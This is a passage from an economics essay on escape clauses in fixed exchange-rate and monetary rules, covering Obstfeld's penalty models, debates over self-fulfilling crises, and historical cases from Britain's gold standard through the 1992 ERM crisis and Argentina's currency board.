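| 4, best | 1.5% | 0.75 | 13.3% | 0.39% | 0.867 | 1.000 | 3.359 |
| 4, second | 1.5% | 0.75 | 83% | 3.0% | 2.402 | 1.000 | 3.359 |
| 4, third | 1.5% | 0.75 | 99% | 4.4% | 3.291 | 1.000 | 3.359 |

In the first case, the escape clause works as intended. The penalty leads to a single outcome, which is better than the outcome under either a rigid rule or discretion. In the second, the government cares much more about protecting employment, and two outcomes are possible, though both are better than a rigid rule.

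Doubling the temptation means the clause can leave things worse than a rigid rule would. In the third case, one outcome is better than a rigid rule and the other is worse. The fourth case has three outcomes, and two are far worse than a rigid rule even though the government is more restrained. In the worst one, the government devalues 99% of the time and expected devaluation is 4.4%, almost the same as the 4.5% under discretion.

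Obstfeld's count omits another self-fulfilling outcome in the second and third cases. If wage-setters expect full discretion, wages rise so much that an override is worth the penalty after every possible shock, which confirms their expectation. In the third case, this outcome means a devaluation of 13.5% per period and a loss of 10.66. The "other" outcomes in the table are then tipping points, because slightly higher expectations lead to full discretion.

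Much of the harm comes in periods when the government keeps its promise. Wages already allow for a devaluation that doesn't happen, so real wages, real interest rates and unemployment are all too high. Obstfeld thought this probably described Italy well. In 1989 its unemployment rate was 12.0%, against an average of 9.6% in the European Community, and its unit labour costs rose by 6.3%, against 2.6%. But he added that Italy's large public debt gave people another reason to doubt its promises, so we can't tell from these figures whether expectations alone were to blame.

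### Raising the penalty

A higher penalty works well as a remedy in the fourth case. According to Obstfeld's formulas, a penalty 10% higher than the supposedly correct one leaves only the good outcome. The government then devalues about 9% of the time instead of 13%, and the loss rises only from 0.867 to about 0.88. A designer who fears the bad outcomes should therefore set the penalty a little too high.

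In the third case, raising the penalty cannot rule out full discretion without also turning the clause into a rigid rule. If the penalty rises by about three quarters, the government stops using the clause even when people trust the rule, but full discretion remains self-confirming until the penalty is about twelve times its original level.

A higher penalty can also create a new ambiguity. In the example economy, a penalty of 4 supports two outcomes. The government overrides either after both shocks, with a loss of 2.71, or only after the bad one, with a loss of 3.41. These losses make the problem milder than at a penalty of 2.2.

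*Equilibrium Under Inflation Targeting in an Infinitely Repeated Game* (Cunha, 2023) studies a central bank that incurs a fixed penalty for missing its inflation target. In a single period, a small penalty changes nothing, a large one makes the bank hit the target, and an intermediate one allows either outcome. With k = 1, no shocks and a target of zero, the intermediate range in the small model runs from 0.5 to 2. These limits are what the bank would gain, before the penalty, by missing the target: 0.5 if people believe in the target and 2 if nobody does.

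When the bank and the public meet year after year, people can also base their expectations on past behaviour, which makes more outcomes possible. Among the outcomes Cunha considers, the target is sure to prevail, however patient the bank is, only if the penalty leaves the bank at least as well off on target as at any other inflation rate that people had foreseen. Cunha calls this a high bar. Cunha's later version, *Equilibrium multiplicity and uniqueness under inflation targeting*, concludes that a target with a penalty reduces the problem but is unlikely to eliminate it on its own. A very high penalty does no harm in his model because the model has no shocks. In an economy with shocks, it would also prevent the overrides that the clause exists to allow.

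### Setting a penalty without knowing the economy

These calculations assume the designer knows the temptation, the shocks and the government's preferences. Obstfeld calls uncertainty about the structure of the economy the most obvious practical obstacle to such schemes, and says it only makes escape clauses look worse.

In the example economy, a small error about k is enough to make the bad outcome possible. Suppose society chooses the apparently safe penalty of 3 because it believes that k is 1, when it is 1.25. The good outcome still exists, with a loss of 3.34. But if wage-setters expect overrides in normal years, overriding in a normal year now saves 3.48, which is more than the penalty, so the bad outcome exists too. Its loss is 5.17, compared with 4.76 under a rigid rule and 4.73 under discretion.

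The government's preferences are just as hard to measure. Obstfeld imagines a dedicated inflation fighter who would accept three years of unemployment 2 points above normal to lower inflation permanently from 1% to zero. This implies that the policymaker closes about 0.735 of the employment gap if there is no temptation, but only 0.503 if k is 1%. At the temptation in his fourth case, closing 0.75 of the gap allows three outcomes, while closing half would allow only one.

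This also limits the gain from appointing someone less accommodating. Going from 0.9 to 0.75, as between the third and fourth cases, leaves bad outcomes in place, though going to one half removes them. But society would have to know which kind of person it was appointing, and that person, like Rogoff's conservative banker, would respond weakly to real emergencies.

### A penalty that rises with the breach

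A fixed penalty is the same for a large devaluation as for a small one. The government therefore does nothing just below the switch point and devalues by a large amount just above it, so a slight change in expectations can produce a large change in behaviour.

A penalty proportional to the size of the breach avoids this jump. In the small model, one extra point of expected devaluation then raises actual devaluation by at most half a point, so the feedback dies out and only one outcome is possible. If the government bears a private penalty of 2 for every point it moves the exchange rate, up or down, expected devaluation in the example economy is 0.2 and the average loss is 2.82, only slightly above the 2.71 from a well-chosen fixed penalty.

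Obstfeld is sceptical of penalties that vary with circumstances. He argues that they would help only if their designers knew the economy in great detail, and that real sanctions clearly do not reflect such knowledge. The results from the small model are more encouraging. If society mistakenly halves the charge, the loss is about 3.0, and if it doubles the charge, the loss is about 3.1. Both losses are smaller than those under discretion or a rigid rule, whereas setting a fixed penalty at 2.2 instead of 3 risks a loss of 4.15.

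Another drawback of the scheme is that the government devalues by 0.1 in a normal year instead of keeping the rule exactly. Small breaches become routine, and it is hard to see how voters or a parliament could fit the punishment to the size of each one, since a minister either loses office or keeps it.

Christiano and Takahashi study a different kind of escape clause, meant to prevent bad expectations. The central bank follows an interest-rate rule while inflation stays within a certain range and switches to direct control of money growth if inflation leaves that range. Self-fulfilling inflation would trigger the switch, and because people know that the bank would not accommodate this inflation, they have no reason to expect it. This works only if the bank can bind itself to make the switch, a kind of commitment that Obstfeld's government cannot make.

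### Doing without the clause

If no available penalty is safe, society can give up the escape clause. Obstfeld suggests this for the third case if there is a substantial risk of the worse outcome. When his units are converted back into average losses, a rigid rule is better in that case if the chance of the worse outcome, with a loss of 2.653, exceeds about 32%. In the fourth case, the worst outcome is so bad that a chance of about 3% is enough. Neither Obstfeld's model nor the small one provides these probabilities, so whoever decides whether to drop the clause must judge how easily people might lose confidence.

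A rigid rule is not always the right fallback. In the example economy with a penalty of 2.2, even the bad outcome is marginally better than a rigid rule. The escape clause should instead be compared with discretion, which is better than the clause if the chance of the bad outcome exceeds about 62%. A government can also adopt a rigid rule only if it can find a penalty high enough to make people believe it will never devalue.

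### Do people really face two possible outcomes?

Several economists doubted that expectations could be so arbitrary. Krugman (1996), in *Are Currency Crises Self-Fulfilling?*, considers a fixed exchange rate that is sure to collapse eventually because the economy is steadily weakening. Investors want to sell the currency just before the collapse. Selling together brings the collapse forward, so each tries to sell earlier still, until the attack happens at the first date it could succeed. The crisis therefore has a definite date, and the country never spends long in a state where either outcome is possible.

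Krugman acknowledges that the argument doesn't apply to Obstfeld's formal model, where wage-setters look only one period ahead. In a comment on Krugman's paper, Timothy Kehoe works through a simplified version in which people can expect either outcome this year, even if they are certain that the government will devalue next year. When he lets the government's losses depend on both this year's and next year's expected exchange rate, certainty about next year narrows the range of conditions in which two outcomes are possible but does not eliminate it.

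Obstfeld replied in the same volume that he had never claimed every fixed exchange rate was vulnerable. Very strong economies keep their rate and very weak ones lose it, so expectations decide the outcome only for economies in between. He also conceded that it is difficult, and perhaps impossible, to use data to isolate the self-fulfilling part of a real crisis.

*Unique Equilibrium in a Model of Self-Fulfilling Currency Attacks* (Morris and Shin, 1998) poses a more fundamental challenge. In the model, speculators pay a cost to bet against a currency and profit if the government gives up the fixed rate. If everyone knows the exact state of the economy, there is a middle range of states in which the government gives up the fixed rate if all speculators attack and keeps it if none do. Morris and Shin then assume that each speculator sees the state of the economy with a small private error.

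That small change leaves only one outcome for each state of the economy. A speculator whose information shows a hopelessly weak economy will attack regardless of what others do. A speculator with a slightly more favorable signal knows that many others may have seen a hopeless one, and so attacks too. The same reasoning runs in the other direction from very strong economies, where nobody attacks. The two lines of reasoning meet at a single threshold, where the expected gain from an attack equals its cost. A higher trading cost moves the threshold and makes crises rarer, so the model can predict a policy's effect, which a model with two outcomes cannot do. Heinemann and Illing (2000), in *Speculative Attacks*, extended the result to a wider class of probability distributions.

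Morris and Shin argued in *Rethinking Multiple Equilibria in Macroeconomic Modeling* (2001) that multiple outcomes are generally a by-product of assuming that people know too much about the economy and each other. In a comment published with the paper, Hélène Rey pointed out that several outcomes become possible again when public information is precise enough relative to private information. Andrew Atkeson objected in a second comment that financial markets produce such public information all the time. If the outcome is certain, the price of a currency option should reveal it, and speculators would then act on the price instead of their private signals.

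Obstfeld's wage-setters, unlike speculators, commit themselves before the shock arrives. But each of them also has to guess what the others expect, so private information about the government's temptation or penalty could matter in a similar way. Araujo, Berriel and Santos (2016), in *Inflation Targeting with Imperfect Information*, apply the approach to a central bank that incurs a penalty for missing its target. According to Cunha's summary, the lowest target that guarantees a single outcome falls as public information becomes noisier. *Inflation Targeting, Credibility and Confidence Crises* explains what this means for a weak central bank, one that can hit its target only in favourable conditions. Such a bank risks a self-confirming loss of confidence if it combines an ambitious target with high transparency, and it may avoid this by choosing a more modest target and disclosing less.

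## What happened when exchange-rate rules were suspended or broken?

Governments have suspended, changed and abandoned exchange-rate rules often enough to allow some test of the theory of rules and discretion. Giovannini (1993), in *Bretton Woods and Its Precursors*, calls the previous hundred years a testing ground for that theory. The test is rough because nobody recorded how costly an override was, so historians have to infer it from what governments endured before they broke a rule. The best evidence of credibility is usually the interest rate that lenders charged.

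### Britain leaves gold and comes back

Under a gold standard, a government fixes the price of gold in its own currency and lets anyone exchange banknotes for gold at that price. Cukierman and colleagues call this the strongest possible commitment to an exchange rate. Britain kept one gold price from 1717 to 1931, but stopped honouring it twice, from 1797 to 1821 and from 1914 to 1925.

The first suspension began on 26 February 1797. France was threatening to invade, depositors were rushing to withdraw money from country banks, and the Bank of England was short of gold. The government released the Bank from its duty to pay gold for its notes and recommended that payments restart by 24 June. But the wars with France lasted until 1815. The Bank lent heavily to the government to pay for them, and the pound lost value abroad. In 1810 a parliamentary committee blamed the Bank's notes for the fall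 and asked for a return to gold within two years, even if the war was still going on. The government refused and disputed that the pound had depreciated at all. It never argued that the war justified staying off gold, because it feared this would damage confidence in the pound.

After the peace, there were plans to resume payments in 1816 and again in 1818, and each time the Bank asked for a postponement. In July 1819 Parliament set a timetable that ran to May 1823. By 1821 the Bank was paying gold at the old price.

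Bordo and Kydland (1992), in *The Gold Standard as a Rule*, argue that Britain was still following its rule in 1797, because the rule had an escape clause that everyone understood. A government could stop paying gold during a major war, provided it went back to the old price afterwards. In their formula, a country goes off gold when a war starts and returns after the war ends, with the same delay for every war.

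Such a clause is valuable because a big war costs more than a government can sensibly raise in taxes at the time, so it has to borrow. Lenders know the government will later be tempted to repay them in money that is worth less. They will lend on better terms if they expect the currency to return to its old value in gold. Bordo and Kydland concede that people will pay less for government bonds whenever they see a war coming, but think easier war finance outweighs this drawback.

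Bordo and Kydland draw part of their evidence from how Britain paid for its wars. From 1793 to 1815, taxes covered 58% of war spending, bonds 40.5%, and newly created money only 1.5%. Bordo and Eugene White had earlier found that the government spread the burden of taxes over time, as theory recommends, but printed less money than a government with no plan to return to gold would have. In the First World War, taxes covered only 31.8%, bonds 64.4% and new money 3.8%. Bordo and Kydland suggest that the successful return to gold in 1821 helped Britain borrow so much a century later. That is plausible, although Britain was by then richer and had a bigger bond market, and might have borrowed as much anyway.

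The American evidence is more direct, because it shows what lenders expected. The United States stopped paying gold in 1862, during its Civil War, and issued paper notes called greenbacks. After the war, Congress voted to withdraw greenbacks in 1866, repealed that law in 1868, and in 1875 voted by a majority of one to set a date for resuming gold payments. Yet bonds that paid in greenbacks yielded less than bonds that paid in gold, which makes sense only if buyers expected greenbacks to rise in value. Charles Calomiris compared the rise they expected with what followed, for each half-year from 1869 to 1878. The errors were close to zero with two exceptions, one of them in early 1876, when the coming presidential election put resumption in doubt. The country returned to gold at the old price on 1 January 1879.

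Italy was off the gold standard for more than half of the period between 1866 and 1912, at first because of a war with Austria and later because of budget deficits. While it was off gold from 1866 to 1883, it paid on average over 2 percentage points more than France to borrow. The gap was about zero from 1884 to 1894, when Italy was on gold. It widened again after Italy left, but fell to half a point after 1902, when Italy was still formally off gold but its budget was often in surplus and its exchange rate was steady. Lenders seem to have cared more about whether the government was behaving as if it would return to gold than about whether the rule was formally in force.

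### How firm was the promise to return?

Bordo and Kydland count Britain's delays in returning to gold after 1815 as discretion, because the emergency was over, and say that each postponement made people doubt that the return would happen. But one could argue that the war lasted until 1818, when the Allies ended their occupation of France, so even the best example of a wartime escape clause had no clear end.

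Restoring the old gold price meant lower prices, which helped creditors and hurt farmers and manufacturers with debts. In Britain, landowners and Birmingham industrialists asked Parliament to fix a lower value for the pound, but they lost. Bordo and Kydland suggest in a note that restricted voting rights held these groups back. In the United States, where more people could vote, opponents of returning to the old gold price nearly won. Britain's promise to return may have been credible partly because many of the people it hurt had no vote.

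Fischer (1988), in *Rules Versus Discretion in Monetary Policy*, rejects the idea that the gold standard ran by rule, because countries left it and came back when they chose, and the Bank of England changed its interest rate as it saw fit to protect its gold. The disagreement is partly about definitions, since Bordo and Kydland call anything that binds policy over time a rule, even if a central bank has to manage it from day to day. Fischer also thinks the gold standard came closer to a rule than later monetary policy did. But his point about leaving and returning is harder to answer, because a government that was deciding as it went along could equally have suspended the gold standard, delayed its return several times and eventually gone back.

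### Three letters to the Bank of England

Britain's second escape clause, for banking panics, developed by accident. An Act of 1844 let the Bank of England issue £14 million of notes without gold behind them and required full gold backing for the rest. The Act made no exception for a panic, though Robert Peel, the prime minister who introduced it, accepted that someone might have to use discretion in a crisis.

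In each of the panics of 1847, 1857 and 1866, the Treasury wrote to the Bank allowing it to exceed the limit if it charged a high interest rate, at least 8% in 1847 and 10% in the two later crises. Holders of notes could exchange them for gold throughout. Fischer writes that the Bank exceeded the limit in several crises and that Parliament usually excused it afterwards, but according to Bordo and Kydland, the Bank exceeded it only in 1857. In 1847 and 1866, the letter alone was enough to calm people.

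A letter could end a panic because people were rushing for notes mainly out of fear that the Bank would run out. Once they knew it could print more, they had less reason to rush. The override also goes unused in Lohmann's model, but there the central banker gives way to avoid it, whereas here the permission itself ended the emergency. Bordo and Kydland argue that the Bank's success as an emergency lender made the promise to pay gold more credible, because a banking panic was one of the few things that could have forced Britain to break it. The crisis of 1866 was Britain's last real banking panic of that era.

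The high interest rate worked differently from the penalties in the theory because borrowers paid it, which kept them from borrowing more than they needed. The decision-makers faced the milder penalty of having to explain themselves to Parliament.

### When lenders forgive a default

Herschel Grossman and John Van Huyck generalized the reasoning behind the wartime suspension in *Sovereign Debt as a Contingent Claim* (1988). They argued that governments that fail to repay their debts can often borrow again because lenders distinguish excusable default, which follows an identifiably bad event, from repudiation, which has no such excuse. Repudiation destroys a government's reputation, but defaulting in a disaster does not, because lenders have already allowed for that possibility in the interest rate and so have not been cheated.

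Suppose lenders want to earn 4% and expect a disaster one year in twenty, in which the government repays nothing. They will charge about 9.5%, because a 95% chance of receiving 1.095 is worth 1.04. The extra 5.5 points are like an insurance premium that the government pays in good years. If the government also defaulted in an ordinary year, lenders would expect more frequent defaults and might refuse to lend at all.

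Bordo and Kydland are stricter about which events count as an excuse. If a government departs from the rule because of a bad outcome that was not among the exceptions in the original plan, they call that discretion. This keeps governments from inventing excuses, but it also denies an excuse to a government hit by a disaster nobody foresaw.

### Bretton Woods and the pound in 1967

The agreement that 44 countries reached at Bretton Woods in 1944 had a written escape clause. Each member fixed a parity, in practice against the US dollar, and could change it only to correct a "fundamental disequilibrium", which the agreement never defined. The member had to propose the change, and the International Monetary Fund could object if the change would take the currency more than 10% from its original parity. A member that went ahead anyway could lose the right to borrow from the Fund, as France did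 from 1948 to 1954.

For Britain, the greater damage was political. The Labour government that took office in October 1964 inherited a large trade deficit and decided at once not to devalue. Labour had devalued the pound in 1949, and its leaders didn't want voters to see it as the party of devaluation. For three years they defended the rate of $2.80 with foreign loans, high interest rates and, in July 1966, spending cuts and a wage freeze. In 1967 the closure of the Suez Canal and a dock strike made the trade figures worse. On 18 November the government devalued by 14%, to $2.40. James Callaghan, who as chancellor had promised to hold the rate, left the Treasury within two weeks. Britain had a trade surplus by 1969, but Labour lost the 1970 election.

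The clause was meant to let countries adjust before a crisis. But a government could hardly discuss a devaluation openly, because people would sell the currency before it happened. It had to deny that it was considering one until the day it devalued. Each denial made the eventual devaluation more embarrassing, so the clause became harder to use the longer the government waited.

Britain's public debt made the exchange rate harder to defend. In *The Logic of Currency Crises*, Obstfeld (1994) describes a trap that he thinks fits Britain in the 1950s and 1960s. If lenders expect a devaluation, they demand higher interest. A government that has to renew a large debt then owes more, which gives it a stronger reason to reduce the debt's real value through devaluation and inflation. Expecting a devaluation can therefore help cause one, as it can through wages.

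In this version of the problem, changing the maturity or currency of the debt can help, as can changing the penalty. If all the debt is long-term and the government has nothing to finance this year, today's interest rate does not affect what it owes, and the trap disappears. Borrowing in foreign currency can have the same effect, because devaluation does not shrink this debt. But Obstfeld shows that a small amount of foreign-currency borrowing can make matters worse. It leaves less domestic-currency debt that devaluation can shrink, so if the bad outcome occurs anyway, the government has to devalue further.

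After 1967, speculators targeted the dollar, on which the system depended. The United States stopped selling gold to foreign governments in August 1971, and by March 1973 the main currencies were floating.

### The European Exchange Rate Mechanism

The European Exchange Rate Mechanism (ERM) began in March 1979. Most members kept their currencies within 2.25% of agreed central rates, and Italy had a wider band of 6%. A government needed the other members' consent to change its central rate, so it could override the rule alone only by leaving.

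Members of the European Monetary System (EMS) agreed to eleven realignments by January 1987, and France devalued against the German mark in 1981, 1982 and 1983. *The Expected Timing of EMS Realignments* uses forward exchange rates, the prices traders agree on for later delivery, to estimate when traders expected the franc to fall. Frequent small realignments corrected for differences in inflation, but they also led people to expect more realignments. After January 1987 governments tried to stop devaluing, partly because they were preparing for a single currency. Obstfeld had this kind of system in mind when he warned in 1991 that an escape clause can do more harm than a rigid rule.

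The European Exchange Rate Mechanism (ERM) was tested after Germany borrowed to pay for reunification and the other members had to match its high interest rates during a recession. On 2 June 1992 Danish voters rejected the Maastricht Treaty, the plan for the single currency. On 16 September the Bank of England raised its interest rate from 10% to 12% and announced a further rise to 15%, but Britain still had to leave the ERM that evening. Italy left too, and Spain devalued.

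Sweden was not a member of the European Exchange Rate Mechanism, but it had tied its currency to the European ones in May 1991. In Obstfeld's account, the Swedish government thought that giving up the fixed rate would damage its long-term credibility, and it wanted to show that it was ready to join the European Community. But a recession made the rate harder to defend. Unemployment had risen from an average of 2.4% in the previous decade to 5.3%, the budget had gone from an average surplus of 2.5% of national income to a deficit of 7.1%, and the banks were too weak to bear high interest rates for long.

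In September the Swedish central bank raised its overnight lending rate to 500% a year, and the krona kept its peg. Interest rates then fell, and the bank's foreign reserves recovered. But when speculators attacked again in November, the government did not repeat the defence. The central bank sold more than 160 billion kronor of foreign currency in six days, and on 19 November it let the krona float.

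Obstfeld gives two reasons for the surrender: the government had already endured as much economic pain as it was willing to, and the penalty for an override had fallen. Sweden had held on partly to impress the European Community, but after Britain and Italy left the ERM, a devaluation looked much more excusable. By the same reasoning, the Danish vote mattered even for countries whose economies it did not affect, because it reduced the reward for holding on. The penalty c is constant in the models, but a foreign referendum was enough to change it.

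In July 1993 speculators attacked the currencies of France, Belgium and Denmark. On 2 August the ERM governments widened the bands to 15% on either side for nearly all members. They had formally amended the rule, but the new bands were so wide that governments had much of the freedom they would have had under discretion.

### Was the crisis of 1992 avoidable?

In *Models of Currency Crises with Self-Fulfilling Features* (1995, published as an article in 1996), Obstfeld argues that speculators' chances of success depend on how much discomfort an attack causes the government. High unemployment makes a government more vulnerable to an attack, and fear of devaluation can then cause a crisis that was not inevitable.

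Krugman thinks that economic conditions alone are enough to explain what happened. France, Italy, Spain, Sweden and Britain all had low or falling inflation and serious recessions. The textbook response was to cut interest rates, but their fixed exchange rates prevented it. The strain grew as estimates of the cost of German reunification kept rising and the recessions continued. France had lower inflation and a smaller budget deficit than Germany, which many people took as proof that the franc was sound. Krugman replies that this is how a country in an unnecessary recession would look.

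Obstfeld's best counterexample in his reply to Krugman is France. The bands of August 1993 would have allowed the franc to fall a long way, yet in 1995 it was not far from its old rate against the mark. The same was true of the currencies of Belgium, whose public debt was as heavy as Italy's, and Denmark. If the old rates had been unsustainable, we would expect these governments to have used their new freedom to devalue. This is good evidence that some of the attacked currencies could have survived, but it has little bearing on Italy, where Obstfeld agrees that a devaluation was coming.

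Neither explanation fits investors' behaviour very well. Obstfeld calculates what a German investor would have earned by holding one-month deposits in three of the currencies, from when each government announced or tightened its peg until the month the peg collapsed.

| Currency | Period | Annual return, in marks | Annual return on mark deposits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italian lira | Jan 1990 to Oct 1992 | 6.42% | 9.22% |
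| Swedish krona | June 1991 to Dec 1992 | −0.12% | 9.73% |
| British pound | Oct 1990 to Oct 1992 | 1.67% | 9.56% |

Investors seem not to have expected the devaluations, since they would otherwise have demanded much higher interest. Obstfeld, in work with Rogoff, has argued that this surprise supports the theory of self-fulfilling crises, because no news in the autumn of 1992 seems big enough to explain the change in expectations. Krugman answers that if self-fulfilling attacks were possible, investors should have charged for that risk too. He suspects that they were short-sighted, but admits that this undermines his own model as well. Peter Garber, another commentator, doubted that the data could ever settle the matter, because an attack that looks arbitrary might reflect a policy change that speculators expected and economists could not observe.

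In Jeanne's model, higher unemployment makes people expect a devaluation, which raises interest rates and so causes more unemployment. A fixed exchange rate with an escape clause can then leave a country with higher and longer-lasting unemployment. Jeanne tried to estimate this feedback for the French franc in 1992–93.

### Why a tough defence can lower credibility

In *Credibility of Policies Versus Credibility of Policymakers*, Masson and Drazen (1994) point out that when a government keeps its exchange rate fixed in a bad year, people learn about the economy as well as the government's determination. If unemployment is slow to fall, the government starts the next year in a worse position, so even a determined one may be more likely to devalue than before. Most theories of reputation, by contrast, predict that a government gains credibility whenever it keeps a rule despite great hardship,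 because people learn how determined it is.

The small model shows how the two effects work against each other. In this example, k is again 1. Half of all years have no shock, a quarter have a shock of +2 and a quarter have one of −2. Wage-setters think the government's penalty for overriding the rule is equally likely to be 3 or 10. In the first year they expect an average devaluation of 0.2, because the government would devalue after a bad shock only if its penalty were 3.

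If the bad shock arrives in the first year and the government keeps the rule, everyone learns that this government assigns a penalty of 10 to breaking it. If the shock has no lasting effect, no shock in the second year can make the government devalue, and expected devaluation falls to zero. But if 1.5 points of the employment gap carry over, a second bad shock would push the gap beyond what even this government will tolerate. The government is then less credible than when it started, even though it has proved its determination, because the chance of a devaluation rises from 12.5% in the first year to 25% in the second and expected devaluation rises to 0.64.

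Masson and Drazen predicted that a tough policy can lower later credibility when unemployment persists. They tested this on the gap between French and German interest rates, which widens when investors fear that the franc will fall, and found support for it. However, they studied only one pair of countries, and other things also moved French interest rates. Sweden seems to fit the theory only in part. Defending the krona in September 1992 exhausted the government's willingness to bear economic pain, as the theory predicts, but interest rates fell for several weeks afterwards, so the defence must at first have impressed investors.

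Never using an escape clause is therefore a poor way to build trust if the damage from keeping the rule accumulates. Overriding the rule early can make a government better able to keep it later, provided people believe the government will return to it.

### Argentina's currency board

Argentina made its exchange-rate rule very hard to break. In 1991, after inflation had reached thousands of per cent, it passed a law that fixed its currency to the dollar and required the central bank to back the money it issued with reserves, an arrangement called a currency board. From 1992 one peso was worth one dollar, and only Congress could change the rate. By 1994 inflation was about 4%.

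People believed Argentina's promise to keep the peso fixed to the dollar, and their belief made breaking it more damaging. Households and firms borrowed in dollars although they earned pesos, banks took most of their deposits in dollars, and the government owed most of its debt in foreign currency. A devaluation would have left many of them unable to pay. The currency board survived its first severe test in 1995, when a crisis in Mexico spread to Argentina and unemployment passed 18%.

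Argentina entered a recession in 1998, and in January 1999 Brazil, its main trading partner, let its currency fall. Argentina kept its one-to-one peg to the dollar for three more years. In July 2001 it cut public wages and pensions by 13%. Savers withdrew their dollars anyway, and at the start of December the government limited cash withdrawals to 250 pesos a week. President Fernando de la Rúa resigned on 20 December after deadly riots. Within days the country announced what was then the largest government default in history. Congress ended the peg on 6 January 2002. By late June a dollar cost about 3.8 pesos, so the peso had lost nearly three quarters of its value. Output fell by about 11% that year, and unemployment exceeded 21%.

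In the small model, a high penalty c for devaluing leads to a late and large break, because the government waits until the employment gap reaches √(2c) and then closes half of it. The smallest possible devaluation is therefore √(c/2), which is 1.2 points when c is 3 and 5 points when c is 50. If the gap starts at zero and widens by one point a year, the government waits about two and a half years when c is 3 and ten years when c is 50.

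In Argentina, the delay also made the break more damaging. During the delay, savers pulled their money out of the banks and the government ran out of lenders, so the devaluation coincided with a banking collapse and a default. The government then converted dollar bank loans at one peso per dollar and most dollar deposits at 1.40 pesos, which left the banks with enormous losses. The whole country bore the damage that had deterred the government from breaking the rule sooner.

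The delay caused only part of the fall. *Pegs and Pain* models an emerging economy in which wages are slow to fall. In the model, a very large drop in the output of tradable goods (two standard deviations) raises unemployment under a fixed rate by more than 20 percentage points, and the best policy is to devalue by more than 50%. A government with full discretion might therefore also have devalued a great deal, but it would have done so sooner, with more money left in the banks. Currency boards do not always end this way. Hong Kong's has operated since 1983 and survived the Asian crisis of 1997–98, but keeping it meant a deep recession and years of falling prices.

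### What the four cases can show about cost and credibility

The gold standard shows that a government can suspend a rule for years and still be trusted if people expect it to restore the rule. Britain and the United States did return to gold, and American bond prices show that investors expected the United States to do so. The evidence that the escape clause caused this trust is weaker. Countries with sound budgets and stable politics could both return to gold and borrow cheaply, whereas Italy lacked those conditions for much of the period. Governments did not adopt their rules at random, so comparing countries cannot separate the effect of the rule from the effects of other differences between them.

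The size of the penalty is even harder to establish. One personal penalty for leaders that researchers can count is loss of office. In 103 developing countries between 1971 and 2003, there were 188 currency crashes, in which the currency fell by at least 25% within a year and much faster than before. The country's leader changed within twelve months of a crash in 27% of cases, compared with 21% in other twelve-month periods. This penalty is real but modest, and part of it may be punishment for the recession that came with the crash. The comparison also leaves out leaders who never devalued because they thought they would lose office if they did.

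Klein and Marion asked when governments give up a fixed exchange rate, using data on Latin American countries and Jamaica from 1957 to 1991. An overvalued currency affected the chance of a devaluation, but so did regular and irregular changes of leader. They interpret a change of leader as changing how much devaluing would hurt a government politically. A new leader can presumably blame the previous one for the devaluation.

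Credibility also depended on whether outsiders could see that the emergency was real and when it ended. People in Britain knew that the country was at war in 1797 and that the war was over by 1815, though the return to gold took six more years. In the later cases, governments broke their rules because of unemployment, debt and falling reserves. Outsiders could see the figures but had to guess how much more the government could or would bear.

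## What if only the decision-maker knows whether the emergency is real?

Outsiders had figures to look at in the currency crises, but a central bank often acts on its own forecast, which they can't see. Canzoneri (1985), in *Monetary policy games and the role of private information*, asked what rules can achieve in that situation. Without the forecast, the public can't tell whether an override responds to a real shock or exploits their trust.

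### Why a forecast is hard to check

Oh and Garfinkel (1990), in *Strategic Considerations in Monetary Policy with Private Information*, work through a variant of Canzoneri's model. The amount of money people want to hold changes from year to year, and an increase pushes prices down unless the central bank supplies more money. The bank can partly predict these changes, but the public can't. The best policy is to raise money growth by exactly the change the bank predicts.

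A law could require this, but the bank would have to report its own prediction, and it has a reason to exaggerate. If people believed the bank and it put equal weights on employment and inflation, it would overstate its prediction by k/2, where k is again the standing temptation. Money growth would match the announced prediction, so the bank would seem to be obeying the law. But wage-setters understand this incentive and ignore the announcement, and average inflation exceeds its target by k, as it would under discretion.

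Later data don't reveal whether the central bank lied about its forecast. The public eventually sees how much money demand changed, but not how much of that change the bank had predicted. People could work out whether it had lied only if its predictions were always right. Concern for its reputation doesn't stop the bank from cheating either, because people can't tell when it has cheated and so can't punish it.

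A central bank can still make a believable announcement if it is vague enough. Suppose the bank must keep money growth constant, k = 1, and the change in money demand it predicts is equally likely to be anywhere between −4 and +4. The bank wants people to expect low inflation, so it is tempted to predict a large increase in money demand. Oh and Garfinkel's condition then implies that the bank can credibly reveal only whether its prediction is above or below −2. Announcing "above −2" tells people little, because it covers three quarters of all cases.

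How much private information a central bank has is an empirical question. In the Minneapolis Fed's *The Veil of Discretion*, the economist Patrick Kehoe says the Federal Reserve should publish its model and numerical targets, and explain any large miss to Congress in detail. That would reduce its private information, though probably not to zero.

### A true and a false emergency

A penalty for overrides partly solves the problem, because the size of the penalty a government will accept shows how bad things are. In the earlier example economy, with its rare shocks of +4 and −4, wage-setters who trust the rule expect a devaluation of 0.11. An override then reduces the government's loss by 13.06 after the bad shock and by 0.62 in a normal year.

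Suppose the government announces a terrible shock whether or not one has occurred, and nobody can check. With a private penalty of 3, the government still gains by acting on a true announcement but not on a false one. Any penalty between 0.62 and 13.06 would have this effect, although one near the bottom of that range would still allow the bad self-fulfilling outcome.

Suppose that an election is coming and the government wants more jobs. Its temptation rises from 1 to 5 in a year without a shock, which wage-setters did not expect. The employment gap it wants to close is 5.11, the same gap that an honest government faces after a shock of +4. Both governments would save 13.06 by overriding, so any penalty would deter either both of them or neither.

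Society's own temptation is still 1, so the honest override reduces its loss by 13.06, while the opportunist's increases it by 7.38. If no penalty can separate the two overrides, society has to permit both or neither. With expected devaluation held at 0.11, permitting both is better only if more than 36% of the overrides would be genuine.

A penalty can more easily separate an opportunist from an honest government when their motives differ less. If the election raised the temptation only to 3, and such years were rare, a penalty of 6 would stop the opportunist but not the honest government. But the penalty would also stop revaluations after good shocks, raising the average loss in years without an opportunist from 2.71 to 3.41.

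*Commitment vs. Flexibility* (Amador, Werning and Angeletos, 2006) finds a similar limit in a model of someone tempted to spend too much now. The paper suggests applying the model to governments that value spending more than citizens do. The decision-maker in the model counts future benefits at only a fraction β of their value. If an emergency makes current spending 1.5 times as valuable, the limit is a β of 1/1.5, or about 0.67. Below that, a government is more eager to spend in an ordinary year than citizens would be in an emergency, and the best arrangement gives it the same budget in both cases.

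When β is above 0.67, society is better off with a separate emergency budget. If β is close enough to 1, society can even reach the ideal, because a slightly biased government doesn't want a budget designed for a catastrophe in an ordinary year. This result requires a clear gap between ordinary years and emergencies, so it doesn't hold when shocks come in every size.

### When a simple cap is enough

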